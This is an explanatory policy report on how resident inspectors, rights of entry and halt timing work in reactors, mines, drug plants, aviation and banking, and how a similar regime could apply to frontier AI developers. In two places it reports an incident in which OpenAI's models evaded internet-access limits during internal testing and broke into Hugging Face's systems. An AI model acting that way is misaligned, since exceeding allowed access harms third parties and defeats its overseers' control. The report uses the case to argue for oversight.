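# On-site regulatory inspectors and timely halts: lessons from reactors, aircraft, drugs and mines for frontier AI labs

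## What on-site regulation is and when a halt counts as timely

On-site regulation means that a regulator places its own staff inside the businesses it oversees, or sends them to inspect a business before it may sell a product. Most regulators rely instead on reports from companies and occasional visits. Governments tend to pay for on-site regulation where an accident could kill many people or bring down other firms, and where regulators would learn of the trouble too late from paperwork. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing among the industries that already have it. The paper proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, with independent evaluators in place of government inspectors.

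Regulators want to learn of dangers early so that someone can stop the activity in time. A halt is an order or forced decision to stop an activity, such as running a reactor, flying an aircraft type, selling a drug, or training or releasing an AI model. Noticing a danger and ordering a halt are separate jobs, often done by people in different buildings.

Resident inspectors are a regulator's employees whose permanent workplace is the site they regulate. Two of them work at Clinton Power Station, a nuclear plant in Illinois, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses reactors. Their work shows how on-site inspectors can notice problems. WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant* reports that they can enter any part of the plant at any hour. They aim to visit every room about every two weeks, sometimes during the night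 shift. Their office is inside the plant, past security that takes a visitor about an hour to clear, and officially counts as federal land. The plant's owner must provide it rent-free, and the NRC brings its own furniture. The federal regulation, as published by FindLaw, suggests 250 square feet and calls for visual and acoustic privacy.

### Five ways to get close to the work

Resident inspectors see the same plant day after day, so they learn what normal operation looks like, and they are often already on site when something goes wrong. Because the agency pays their salaries even in years without incidents, the arrangement suits industries with few sites and large hazards.

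Meat inspectors at slaughterhouses are supposed to examine every animal, whereas a resident inspector at a reactor samples what goes on there. In the United States, nobody may slaughter an animal for human food unless an inspector is present to examine it alive and then to examine the carcass and its parts. The industry calls this continuous inspection, a term that AgGateway's glossary entry *continuous inspection* also applies to the visits, at least once a day, that inspectors make to plants that only process meat. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the Agriculture Department's meat inspectorate, has its staff on the line work carcass by carcass, according to its *Slaughter Food Safety Standard* (2020). If badly prepared carcasses make proper inspection impossible at the current speed, the inspector in charge can require the plant to slow the line, under the regulation in the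 eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules.

Drug regulators rely heavily on pre-approval inspections. Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, its staff visit the drug maker's site to check that the plant and the submitted data match the application. The agency has strong leverage at this stage because the company cannot sell the drug without its approval. After approval, the FDA loses that leverage and may not inspect the factory again for a long time.

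Banking supervisors do much of their work from their own offices. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These teams spent most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the banks sent in. They also met the banks' managers regularly and could demand more information when an answer seemed inadequate. Some supervisors, such as the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keep staff permanently in bank offices, while British regulators tend not to. A dedicated off-site team knows one firm very well, but what it can see depends a good deal on what the firm records and hands over.

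Aviation also uses delegated certification, which hardly looks like inspection. The regulator lets the manufacturer's own employees make compliance findings on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, relies on delegation for much of its detailed technical work. The advantage is that these employees already know the design, attend the meetings and don't need permission to enter, but they are paid by the company whose product they are judging.

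Real systems mix these. In a rule for pig slaughterhouses, FSIS (2019) shifted part of the sorting to company employees, who remove unfit animals and trim visible defects before government inspectors examine anything. FSIS expected to assign fewer inspectors as a result, but it kept a federal inspector at the line and retained the power to slow or stop it.

### Six steps from the door to the stop

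However a regulator arranges its presence, a halt that begins with an inspector requires the same steps: entry, observation, recognition, report, decision and execution.

An inspector first needs a right of entry, which is a legal power to enter premises and examine records or equipment without the owner's consent. Observation means that the inspector sees the sign of danger, which won't happen if it is in a room, log or file that the inspector never opens. Recognition can be difficult. When the Clinton reactor abruptly shut itself down one January, the inspectors at first knew only that it had shut down, WGLT reports. The cause turned out to be an electrical fault 17 miles away.

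Next the inspector reports the deficiency up through the agency, where colleagues may question the report, ask for more evidence or rank it below other business. If the agency accepts the documented deficiency as real, it becomes a finding. Someone with the authority to order a halt then decides whether to do so. In a slaughterhouse that person may be standing at the line, whereas in other industries only senior officials who have never seen the site have that authority. Execution covers the steps needed to actually stop the activity, such as operators shutting down a reactor, airlines grounding a fleet or pharmacies taking a drug off their shelves.

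Stationing an inspector inside the plant shortens the time it takes to observe a problem, and probably the time it takes to recognize it, since a resident inspector knows the place. It doesn't by itself speed up the decision to halt. When a regulator delegates inspection to a company's own employees, experts examine the product but report through their employer. Inspecting before approval makes the decision comparatively easy, since the regulator only has to withhold approval, but it leaves a long period afterwards when nobody is watching.

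### The timeliness test

Two lengths of time settle whether the chain worked. The warning lead time is the time between the first sign an inspector could have noticed and the harm. It starts running when the sign appears, whether or not anyone is there to look. The halt delay runs from that same first sign to the moment the activity actually stops, and it is a sum:

halt delay = observation + recognition + report + decision + execution

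Each term is the time that step takes. The observation delay includes any wait for an inspector to enter the site. A halt is timely if the halt delay is shorter than the warning lead time.

At a hypothetical chemical plant, a weld on a storage tank begins to leak on day 0. If nobody intervenes, the tank will burst on day 30, so the warning lead time is 30 days. The table shows three versions of the same regulator, with the delays in days.

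| Step | Visiting inspector | Resident inspector | Resident inspector, slower decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Recognition | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Report | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halt delay | 36 | 18 | 38 |
| Result | 6 days late | 12 days to spare | 8 days late |

Stationing an inspector at the plant saves 18 days and turns a late halt into a timely one. But if the agency also starts sending such cases to a committee, and the decision takes 30 days instead of 10, the halt comes 2 days later than it did under the old system of visits. Even if the inspector saw the leak the moment it began, the halt would be 6 days late, because the four later steps take 36 days in total. With a resident inspector, the decision has to take less than 22 days for the halt to be timely.

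The numbers in the example are made up. A real regulator does not know when the tank will burst, so it has to guess the lead time. If it guesses cautiously, it will halt some plants that would have been fine.

Fire engineers make the same comparison and add a margin for the uncertainty. Under ISO's *Fire-safety engineering* (2009), a building design is acceptable if the time available for escape exceeds the time people need by some margin. The time needed is also a sum: detecting the fire, warning the occupants, their recognition that the warning is real, whatever they do before they start to leave, and the walk to safety. The walk is easy to calculate, but studies of real and simulated emergencies showed that what people do before they set off can take up the largest part of the escape time. An agency deliberating over an inspector's report is in a similar position, because it has been warned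 but has not yet acted.

The time available to act can also shrink. In *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, Cleary (2014) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used fire tests on mock-up foam chairs to estimate how sensitive an alarm must be for people to get out. Working alarms roughly halve the risk of dying in a reported home fire. Yet in fatal fires where the alarm operated, a third of the victims were fatally injured while trying to escape or to rescue someone else. Modern foam furniture burns so fast that some people run out of time even after a proper warning.

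### A regulator that wrote the test down

International nuclear inspection comes closest to an official version of the timeliness test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. To plan its inspections, it estimates each material's "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds of the same materials, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Materials with shorter conversion times need more frequent inspection. The IAEA makes these estimates deliberately pessimistic by assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else, and by leaving out the time for transport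 and final assembly.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) thought the 7 to 10 days about right. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he was puzzled by the agency's goal at the time of detecting a diversion of such material within one month. Inspectors could meet that goal and still arrive about three weeks after the bomb parts were finished.

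Cochran's second objection was that the steps after detection would take too long. Even if inspectors caught the diversion within days, the agency's staff would still have to write a report for its Board of Governors, the Board would have to take the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments would have to apply pressure. He argued that there was not enough time even for the first two of these steps. If he was right, more frequent inspection alone would not have produced a timely halt for the most dangerous materials.

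The IAEA also aims to deter violations. A government that expects to be caught may never begin one, in which case no halt is necessary. The agency considers this effect essentially impossible to quantify, however, and deterrence does little to prevent accidents like the leaking weld.

### What there is to halt in an AI company

Stopping a reactor has a clear physical result, but what it means to halt an AI model depends on how far along the model is. A developer begins with a training run, in which thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in training. The model then goes through post-training, which includes refining it for specific tasks and to which the *International AI Safety Report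 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company uses the model in its own research and operations, often before any public release. Release may mean selling access to a model that stays on the company's computers, or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Halting a training run means stopping the chips. The company could resume the next day from the last checkpoint, so a lasting order has to cover the saved copies as well. Halting internal deployment means cutting off staff access to the model and shutting down any AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that run on it. Halting a release means blocking or postponing it, much like withholding approval from a drug. After release, the company can switch off a model it hosts, but no order can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

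A halt at the release stage can also come too late. Charnock and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A regulator that reviews models only at release would not yet have received an application when the damage happened.

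## The legal right to enter, and the price of refusing

Any time an inspector spends arguing at the gate adds to the halt delay. US inspectors have a right of entry in nuclear power, mining, drugs, aviation and banking. Congress granted these powers at different times, and they differ in what an inspector may examine, whether the company gets a warning, and the consequences of refusing.

### Five rights of entry

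A reactor owner must let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities, and any nuclear material it holds under its license. The regulation, as published by FindLaw, also requires the owner to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the site's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Employees and contractors may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

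The comparison with plant employees came from comments on the draft rule, and the NRC adopted the commenters' wording, but some disagreements remained. One plant operator wanted escorts to accompany inspectors and warned that it might have to call one in outside working hours, which it considered a minor delay. Concerns from the NRC's regional offices led the agency's lawyers to issue guidance on what "immediate unfettered access" means.

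Section 103 of the Mine Act (*Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping* in the U.S. Code) allows mine inspectors to enter any mine and bars anyone from giving advance notice of a safety inspection. Inspectors must make a full inspection of every underground mine at least four times a year and of every surface mine at least twice. Gassy mines get extra visits at irregular intervals. An inspector must come at least once every five working days if a mine releases more than a million cubic feet of explosive gas in 24 hours, every ten if it releases more than 500,000, and every fifteen if it releases more than 200,000.

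Miners can also summon an inspector. A miners' representative, or any miner at a mine without one, can report a suspected violation or imminent danger in writing, and the government must then inspect as soon as possible. The company receives a copy of the complaint without the miner's name.

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires FDA inspectors to present credentials and a written notice when they arrive at a factory. They may enter at reasonable times and, in a drug factory, examine anything that bears on whether the drugs comply with the law, including files, processes and controls. They may not inspect financial or pricing data, most sales and personnel data, or research data, apart from research on new drugs and some other products that companies must already report to the agency. The FDA can also demand records before or instead of a visit if it explains why it wants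 them. A December 2022 provision covers the places where companies run the studies behind their applications and gives inspectors access to any electronic system that holds the relevant records.

Inspectors hand over the written notice at the door, so it gives the factory no time to prepare. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) explains that the agency usually does not announce inspections of drug factories that are routine or prompted by a specific concern. It generally calls ahead before pre-approval inspections and most inspections abroad, so that the right people and records will be there.

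Federal aviation law lets the FAA reinspect an aircraft manufacturer "at any time" and does not require it to warn the company. Under *Inspections and tests* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that holds a production certificate, the FAA's permission to manufacture an approved design, must let the FAA inspect its quality system, facilities, technical data and products. FAA staff may also watch any tests they need to see, including tests at a supplier's plant. Congress did not set how often they should visit, but in 2024 it told the agency to review how it decides this and to make sure its method accounts for the added risk when a factory speeds up production.

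The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* lets bank examiners examine "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, decides how often to examine them. Until 1980, the law required two examinations a year. The statute has no rule about giving banks advance notice.

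### What a refusal costs

Some penalties for refusing entry are small. In July 1978 the president of a Wisconsin quarry company sent a federal inspector away about an hour into a visit to check whether the company had corrected 25 earlier violations. The government proposed a civil penalty of $1,000, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), and sought a court order to make the company admit its inspectors. A large company could easily afford $1,000 to keep an inspector out, so the government depended on the court to get its inspectors in.

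Banking law combines a small penalty with a severe one. If a national bank's affiliate refuses an examination, the bank can owe up to $5,000 a day ($100 until 1989) and can also forfeit its franchise, the right to operate as a national bank. A separate criminal law, the U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023), allows up to five years in prison for anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination.

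The NRC's access rule sets no penalty, but the agency can fine an owner that breaks its rules, and it can suspend or revoke the owner's license. The FAA can suspend or revoke a manufacturer's certificate if safety and the public interest require it. The company normally gets a chance to answer first, and an appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The company then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an airline's failure to produce a required record on request is by itself grounds for suspension.

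Federal law already prohibited drug makers from refusing entry to an FDA inspector, but in 2012 Congress added a penalty that applies to the drugs themselves. If the owner of a factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit one, the law deems the drugs made there adulterated, and companies may not sell adulterated drugs in the United States. The FDA therefore doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drugs, which would be hard to do without seeing the factory. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

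The four verbs cover much more than locking an inspector out. The FDA's examples include leaving an inspector in a conference room without documents for an unreasonable time, sending the staff home and claiming that the factory is not producing anything, and stopping production so that nobody can watch it. A company may also be limiting an inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or locks the file so that the inspector cannot search or sort it. The agency accepts reasonable explanations, such as the need for an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. The guidance is not binding, so a company could still argue in court that its conduct was reasonable.

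Because the penalty applies to the product, it grows with the value of what the company is selling. It also gives the FDA leverage over factories abroad, where its staff cannot rely on an American court to order that they be let in.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

A statute may authorize entry and still violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) began at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees safety in most American workplaces, asked to see the area where employees worked. Nobody had complained about the business; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, and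 Barlow turned him away.

The government argued that inspectors would lose the advantage of surprise if they needed warrants, because an owner could fix or hide some hazards while the inspectors got one. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow. It expected most owners to consent and pointed out that a judge could issue a warrant without first notifying the business. The Court seems to have been right about consent, at least for drug factories. In fiscal 1988 the FDA carried out more than 20,000 inspections and sought warrants for only twelve.

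The Court left an exception for "closely regulated" industries such as liquor and firearms, whose owners know when they enter the business that the government will inspect it. Three years later, in the quarry case, it applied similar reasoning to mines. It noted that mining was among the country's most hazardous industries, that Congress had reasonably concluded that warrants would hinder effective inspection, and that the Mine Act set the frequency of inspections and the standards inspectors would apply. OSHA's statute, by contrast, covered nearly every workplace and let inspectors choose which ones to search. The D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, cited the quarry decision as authority for mine inspections without warrants. A judge at the FMSHRC, the commission that hears mine safety disputes, had earlier treated it as generally decisive when the coal company Peabody contested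 access to accident records kept in a mine office.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned this reasoning into a three-part test. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. The case involved a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, whose owner had to register, pay a fee and keep a record of vehicles and parts. Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that if these requirements made a business closely regulated, few businesses would escape that label.

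The Court was much stricter in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), where it voted 5–4 to strike down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. The majority counted only four industries that the Court had ever placed in the exception: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not belong with them because running a hotel did not pose a clear and significant risk to the public, even though hotels needed licenses and had to follow tax and sanitation rules. The city had to let a hotel ask a neutral official to review a demand for its records before penalizing it for refusing.

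### Would AI development count as closely regulated?

Under current law, frontier AI developers almost certainly do not fall within the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. No federal statute licenses them, sets detailed safety standards for them or schedules inspections. Los Angeles hotels were more heavily regulated than that and still fell outside the exception. If an official entered an AI company's offices over its objection today, the company could also challenge the inspection as unconstitutional on the more basic ground that no law authorized it.

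Congress could change this, and the novelty of the industry need not prevent it. Stone quarries had no long history of regulation when the Court decided the quarry case, but the Court looked instead at how thorough and regular the regulation was. It reasoned that if the length of that history alone decided the matter, inspectors could never enter a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant.

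The government would have a good argument about concealment. In the mining case, the Court quoted a Senate report on the "notorious ease" with which operators could hide hazards if warned. An AI company could change an AI agent's permissions, or the settings of the software that monitors it, in minutes. The developer's lawyers would reply that most of the company's work is ordinary software work, and that *Patel* kept the exception narrow. They would also argue that the danger is less well established than it was in mining, which had a long record of deaths when Congress acted. The government could point to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, though one incident is weak evidence compared with that record.

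A statute modeled closely on the Mine Act would probably survive a court challenge. But because the inspection system has to work quickly, the statute's drafters should not rely on that, and should assume that inspectors will sometimes need a warrant.

Getting a warrant might add only a day or two if the agency prepares well. An administrative warrant is easier to get than the kind police use to search a house. The agency has to show that it chose the company under reasonable and neutral standards, such as a published inspection schedule, but it doesn't need reason to believe that the company broke the law. A judge can issue the warrant without hearing from the company, and an inspector can get one before setting out. In a true emergency, officials may be able to enter without one.

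Litigation causes the long delays. Barlow turned the inspector away on September 11, 1975. The government waited about three months before asking a court to order him to comply, and it presented him with the order on January 5, 1976, 116 days after the first visit. He refused again. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor in May 1978, more than two and a half years after that visit. The government won the quarry case, but it took nearly three years. In the example of the leaking tank, the regulator with a resident inspector had 12 days to spare. Its halt would still have been timely if it had needed two days to get a warrant, but a 116-day dispute would have ended long after the tank burst.

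The Court noted in *Patel* that if police suspected a hotel of planning to tamper with its register, they could guard it until the hearing. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to copy disputed logs to storage that the developer's staff cannot alter, which would preserve the evidence while the inspector waited to read it.

### What AI laws give officials now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a right of entry. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or through other technical means, including access to source code. A provider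 that refuses or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers allow officials to examine a model, but neither article lets them enter a developer's offices, sit with its staff or watch how it uses a model internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission might have trouble demanding access to an unreleased model, even if the company's own engineers already relied on it.

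The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these companies. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The company arranges the testing, so the code gives officials no access of their own.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.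 The law gives officials no right to enter a developer's premises or inspect the systems behind the summaries, so they must largely trust the company's account unless an employee contradicts it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It too depends on what companies report, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

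Illinois went further with SB 315 (2026), which, according to Charnock and colleagues, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor can compare the company's published promises with its practice, which a state official reading a summary cannot do. But the company picks and pays the auditor, and a problem that begins the day after one audit could go unexamined for almost a year.

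The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work with access like an employee's, which is more than any of these American laws require. But the companies would remain free to narrow that access later, and the evaluators would have no statutory right of entry to invoke.

### Drafting an AI entry statute

A short entry clause in a surface coal mine regulation, published on FindLaw, lets inspectors enter without notice or a warrant, copy records, examine monitoring equipment and take photographs as evidence. But they may need a warrant to enter a building. Most of what matters at a surface mine is outdoors, while nearly everything at an AI company is in a building or on a computer. The same exception would therefore remove most of the inspectors' right to enter without a warrant, so an AI statute would have to name those places and systems explicitly.

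**Remote systems.** The NRC's standard of access equivalent to that of regular employees would work well here if the statute specified which employees. Charnock and colleagues propose those who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. An inspector would get an account that can read training records, checkpoints, agent logs and monitoring alerts, and could query models directly, from the office or from a secure location elsewhere. The ban on announcing an inspector's presence should also cover remote access, so that the company does not tell its teams which logs the inspector is opening. Security staff would still have to record what the account does, in case someone steals it. Making the inspector ask an employee to run every search would lead to a dispute like the one over escorts at nuclear plants.

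The FDA's power to demand records without a visit would also be useful for overseeing AI labs. But copying its exclusion for research data would be a mistake, because experiments on unreleased models are research data and may show the first signs of danger.

Many developers train or run models on computers that belong to another company, so the statute would have to cover cloud providers too, much as FAA inspectors can follow an aircraft maker's work to a supplier's factory. The provider can show how many chips a customer is using and when, which would let an inspector check whether the developer has disclosed all its large training runs. The provider may not be able to see what is running on the chips, so the developer would still have to give access to the contents. Both should have to preserve logs as soon as an inspector asks. If the data center is abroad, an American inspector has no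 automatic right to enter it. Congress could follow the drug rule and bar a developer from selling a model in the United States if the developer refuses to open the foreign site where it trained the model.

**Trade secrets.** Developers have good reason to worry about what an inspector might take away, because a few pages describing a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Drug inspectors routinely see trade secrets, and federal law prohibits them from disclosing them. Under the same approach, an AI developer could control how sensitive material leaves the building but could not stop the inspector from seeing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks for evaluators, limits on what they can take offsite, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. If the government used private inspectors, it could start from the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's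 rules for the independent organizations that inspect some medical device factories. These organizations cannot have financial ties to manufacturers, must keep what they see confidential, and must publish conflict-of-interest disclosures every year.

A fixed minimum number of inspections would help the statute survive a constitutional challenge, and Congress could require more frequent inspections for more capable models, as it did for mines that release more methane. Employees should be able to request an inspection without the company learning their names. The statute could presume that a developer has failed its safety requirements if it delays or limits an inspection without a reasonable explanation. Providing trimmed or unsearchable logs should count as limiting an inspection. The developer would need a quick way to contest that presumption. The FAA's emergency procedure, which allows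 48 hours to object and five days for a ruling, is a reasonable model. The inspector's access would continue during that time.

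## What resident inspectors at nuclear plants do and see

Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants rarely have to argue for access, so their record shows how much inspectors notice when they have it.

### How the program grew

Until the late 1970s, inspectors traveled to reactors from regional offices. A typical operating plant received about two visits a month, each lasting two to five days. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) states that these inspectors spent only about a quarter of their working time on inspection. At the plant, they mostly read documents and spent only about a fifth of their time watching people work.

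In mid-1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial at two locations, basing an inspector near a cluster of reactors at each. By the end of the trial in late 1976, inspectors were spending more time at the plants and knew them better. The NRC then considered going further, with options including round-the-clock inspection and constant monitoring of control rooms. It decided to base at least one full-time inspector at each site, which would more than double the time inspectors spent there for about 30% more money. Round-the-clock inspection would have cost far more, and the NRC didn't expect it to make inspectors more useful in proportion.

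The commissioners approved the program in June 1977, and the first residents moved to their sites in 1978. The NRC had planned to have 22 residents in place by the end of September 1978 but had only eight, because it was hard to relocate people at short notice. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. That July the commissioners decided to put at least two residents at most sites. By 1981 every operating plant had residents (Lochbaum 2014, *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*).

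### An ordinary day

Residents visit the control room, watch the operators and read their logbook, which also covers the shifts when no inspector was there. They go to the plan-of-the-day meeting, where managers discuss equipment problems and upcoming work. They walk through parts of the plant and ask employees whether they have safety concerns.

Residents also read the plant's corrective action database, where employees are supposed to file a condition report when they find something wrong. The company must then decide how serious the problem is and fix it. The reports let inspectors follow far more equipment than two people could check in person, but only if employees file them and describe the problems accurately.

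Some of the work is slow and detailed. Before a safety test, a resident may check that the instruments are calibrated, then watch the test, verify the calculations and see that the equipment goes back into service. After maintenance, a resident may check that workers left the valves and switches in the right positions.

Residents talk to a supervisor in the regional office almost every day. They also get calls at home. In one early case that Greher and colleagues describe, a reactor in the Midwest shut down late at night and the company phoned the resident, who went back to the plant, found no serious problem and told NRC headquarters that the company had responded properly.

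The job also involves a lot of paperwork. Between October 1978 and June 1979, residents spent just over half of their working time inspecting, 16% writing up the results, and 19% on other support work, such as answering requests from other NRC offices.

### Who the inspectors are, and how much they can check

The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Many have engineering or science degrees, and some previously worked in the nuclear industry or the Navy's nuclear program. To qualify, they must satisfy a board of at least three people who test how they would handle situations they are likely to face. They take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years and cannot stay at one plant for more than seven years.

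No one inspector is an expert in everything at a nuclear plant, so residents rely on specialists from the regional offices and headquarters. In a survey by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, only 52% of residents said they received timely, high-quality technical support. Lochbaum, a former instructor at the NRC's training center, recalled the agency training a new recruit with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor to work on the other. Vacancies are also a problem, with seven resident offices falling below 90% staffing in 2025, according to the NRC.

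The NRC sets a minimum number of inspections for each topic, rather than a fixed percentage of plant activity to cover. For example, its fire protection procedure called for 16 to 24 samples until 2026. Before the 2026 cuts, the baseline program, which is the minimum inspection that every plant receives, took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, including visits by regional specialists. That is roughly one person's working year. By comparison, Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant in Ohio, had 123 engineers in 2001, even after a decade of staff cuts. Inspectors therefore see only a very small part of the work, so it matters a lot which part they choose.

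### What residents have caught

In the clearest examples from the program's first years, residents quickly established that nothing was wrong. One resident in the Northeast surveyed a spill from a truck suspected of carrying radioactive material and assured the local authorities that there was no contamination. The companies liked having residents to discuss technical problems and explain the rules, but they would not say that residents made their plants safer.

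*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that over the past decade inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how well plants identify and fix their own problems. Only 12 ranked above the lowest grade of significance, and none of those came from the teams that visited each plant every two years to review its corrective action program. King, the NRC's senior staff official, concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their routine work.

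An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, 2026). This is good evidence that regular contact with a plant helps inspectors find problems. It doesn't show how many accidents they prevented, since nobody knows which of those problems the company would have found by itself.

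### Davis-Besse: seeing the signs without understanding them

The residents at Davis-Besse noticed that their reactor was leaking, and they told the regional office many times. They didn't realize that the leak was eating through the reactor's lid.

Operators of this type of reactor dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks, it flashes into steam and leaves the acid behind. The acid does little damage as dry crystals but can quickly corrode ordinary steel when wet. Tests simulating leaks from nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid, suggested that the acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year.

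On March 5, 2002, while the plant was shut down for refueling, workers repairing a cracked nozzle saw it tip to one side. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches next to it. The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel and reached a thin stainless steel lining. The lining had held back the pressure of the cooling water, which it was not designed to do. If it had burst, the reactor would have begun losing its coolant.

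The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed later in 2002, describes years of warning signs:

- **Clogged air coolers.** Boric acid built up on the coolers inside the containment building, which encloses the reactor. Workers cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999. The company mainly blamed a change it had made to some piping, but workers had to clean the coolers another 11 times after it reversed the change.
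- **Rust in the filters.** Workers normally replaced the filters in a radiation monitor once a month. From late 1998 they had to do it much more often, sometimes daily. In May 1999 a reddish-brown material began to collect on the filters. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide and said it had probably come from a very small steam leak.
- **Unexplained water loss.** The reactor had normally lost less than 0.1 gallons a minute to leaks that the operators couldn't trace. After May 1999 the figure stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons.
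- **Deposits on the lid.** The company found boric acid there during the refueling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000.

Many NRC employees knew about the leak, including the residents and their supervisor. The supervisor repeatedly noted its symptoms in his daily logbook over about three years, and said he normally raised such issues at the regional office's morning staff meeting.

The residents had their best chance to catch the corrosion in April 2000, when the plant shut down to refuel. *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* (Collins, 2004) lists the Inspector General's conclusions about that shutdown. Both residents reviewed a condition report that described boric acid corrosion, but they did not recognize its significance or pass the information on to regional managers. A resident also saw a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid, which Congress's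 audit agency later reproduced (GAO, 2004). The senior resident did not tell his supervisor about the deposits or follow up with an inspection.

Part of the explanation is that the inspectors didn't know what they were looking at. Notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that neither resident had received training on boric acid, and that they and their supervisor had not watched the company's videos of the lid. But training wasn't always enough. Some of the plant's own staff had taken a course explaining that red or brown deposits were a sign of corrosion, and had answered a test question about it, but still didn't grasp what the color implied.

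The residents also had little reason to doubt the reassuring explanation. The NRC and the industry generally expected deposits on a hot reactor lid to be dry and therefore fairly harmless. Some of the agency's staff knew of the tests showing much faster corrosion, but most did not. The company attributed the deposits to leaking joints above the lid, although it had found no such leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998. The crew that cleaned the lid in 2000 left some of the acid behind, but the company's quality auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the lid or the videos.

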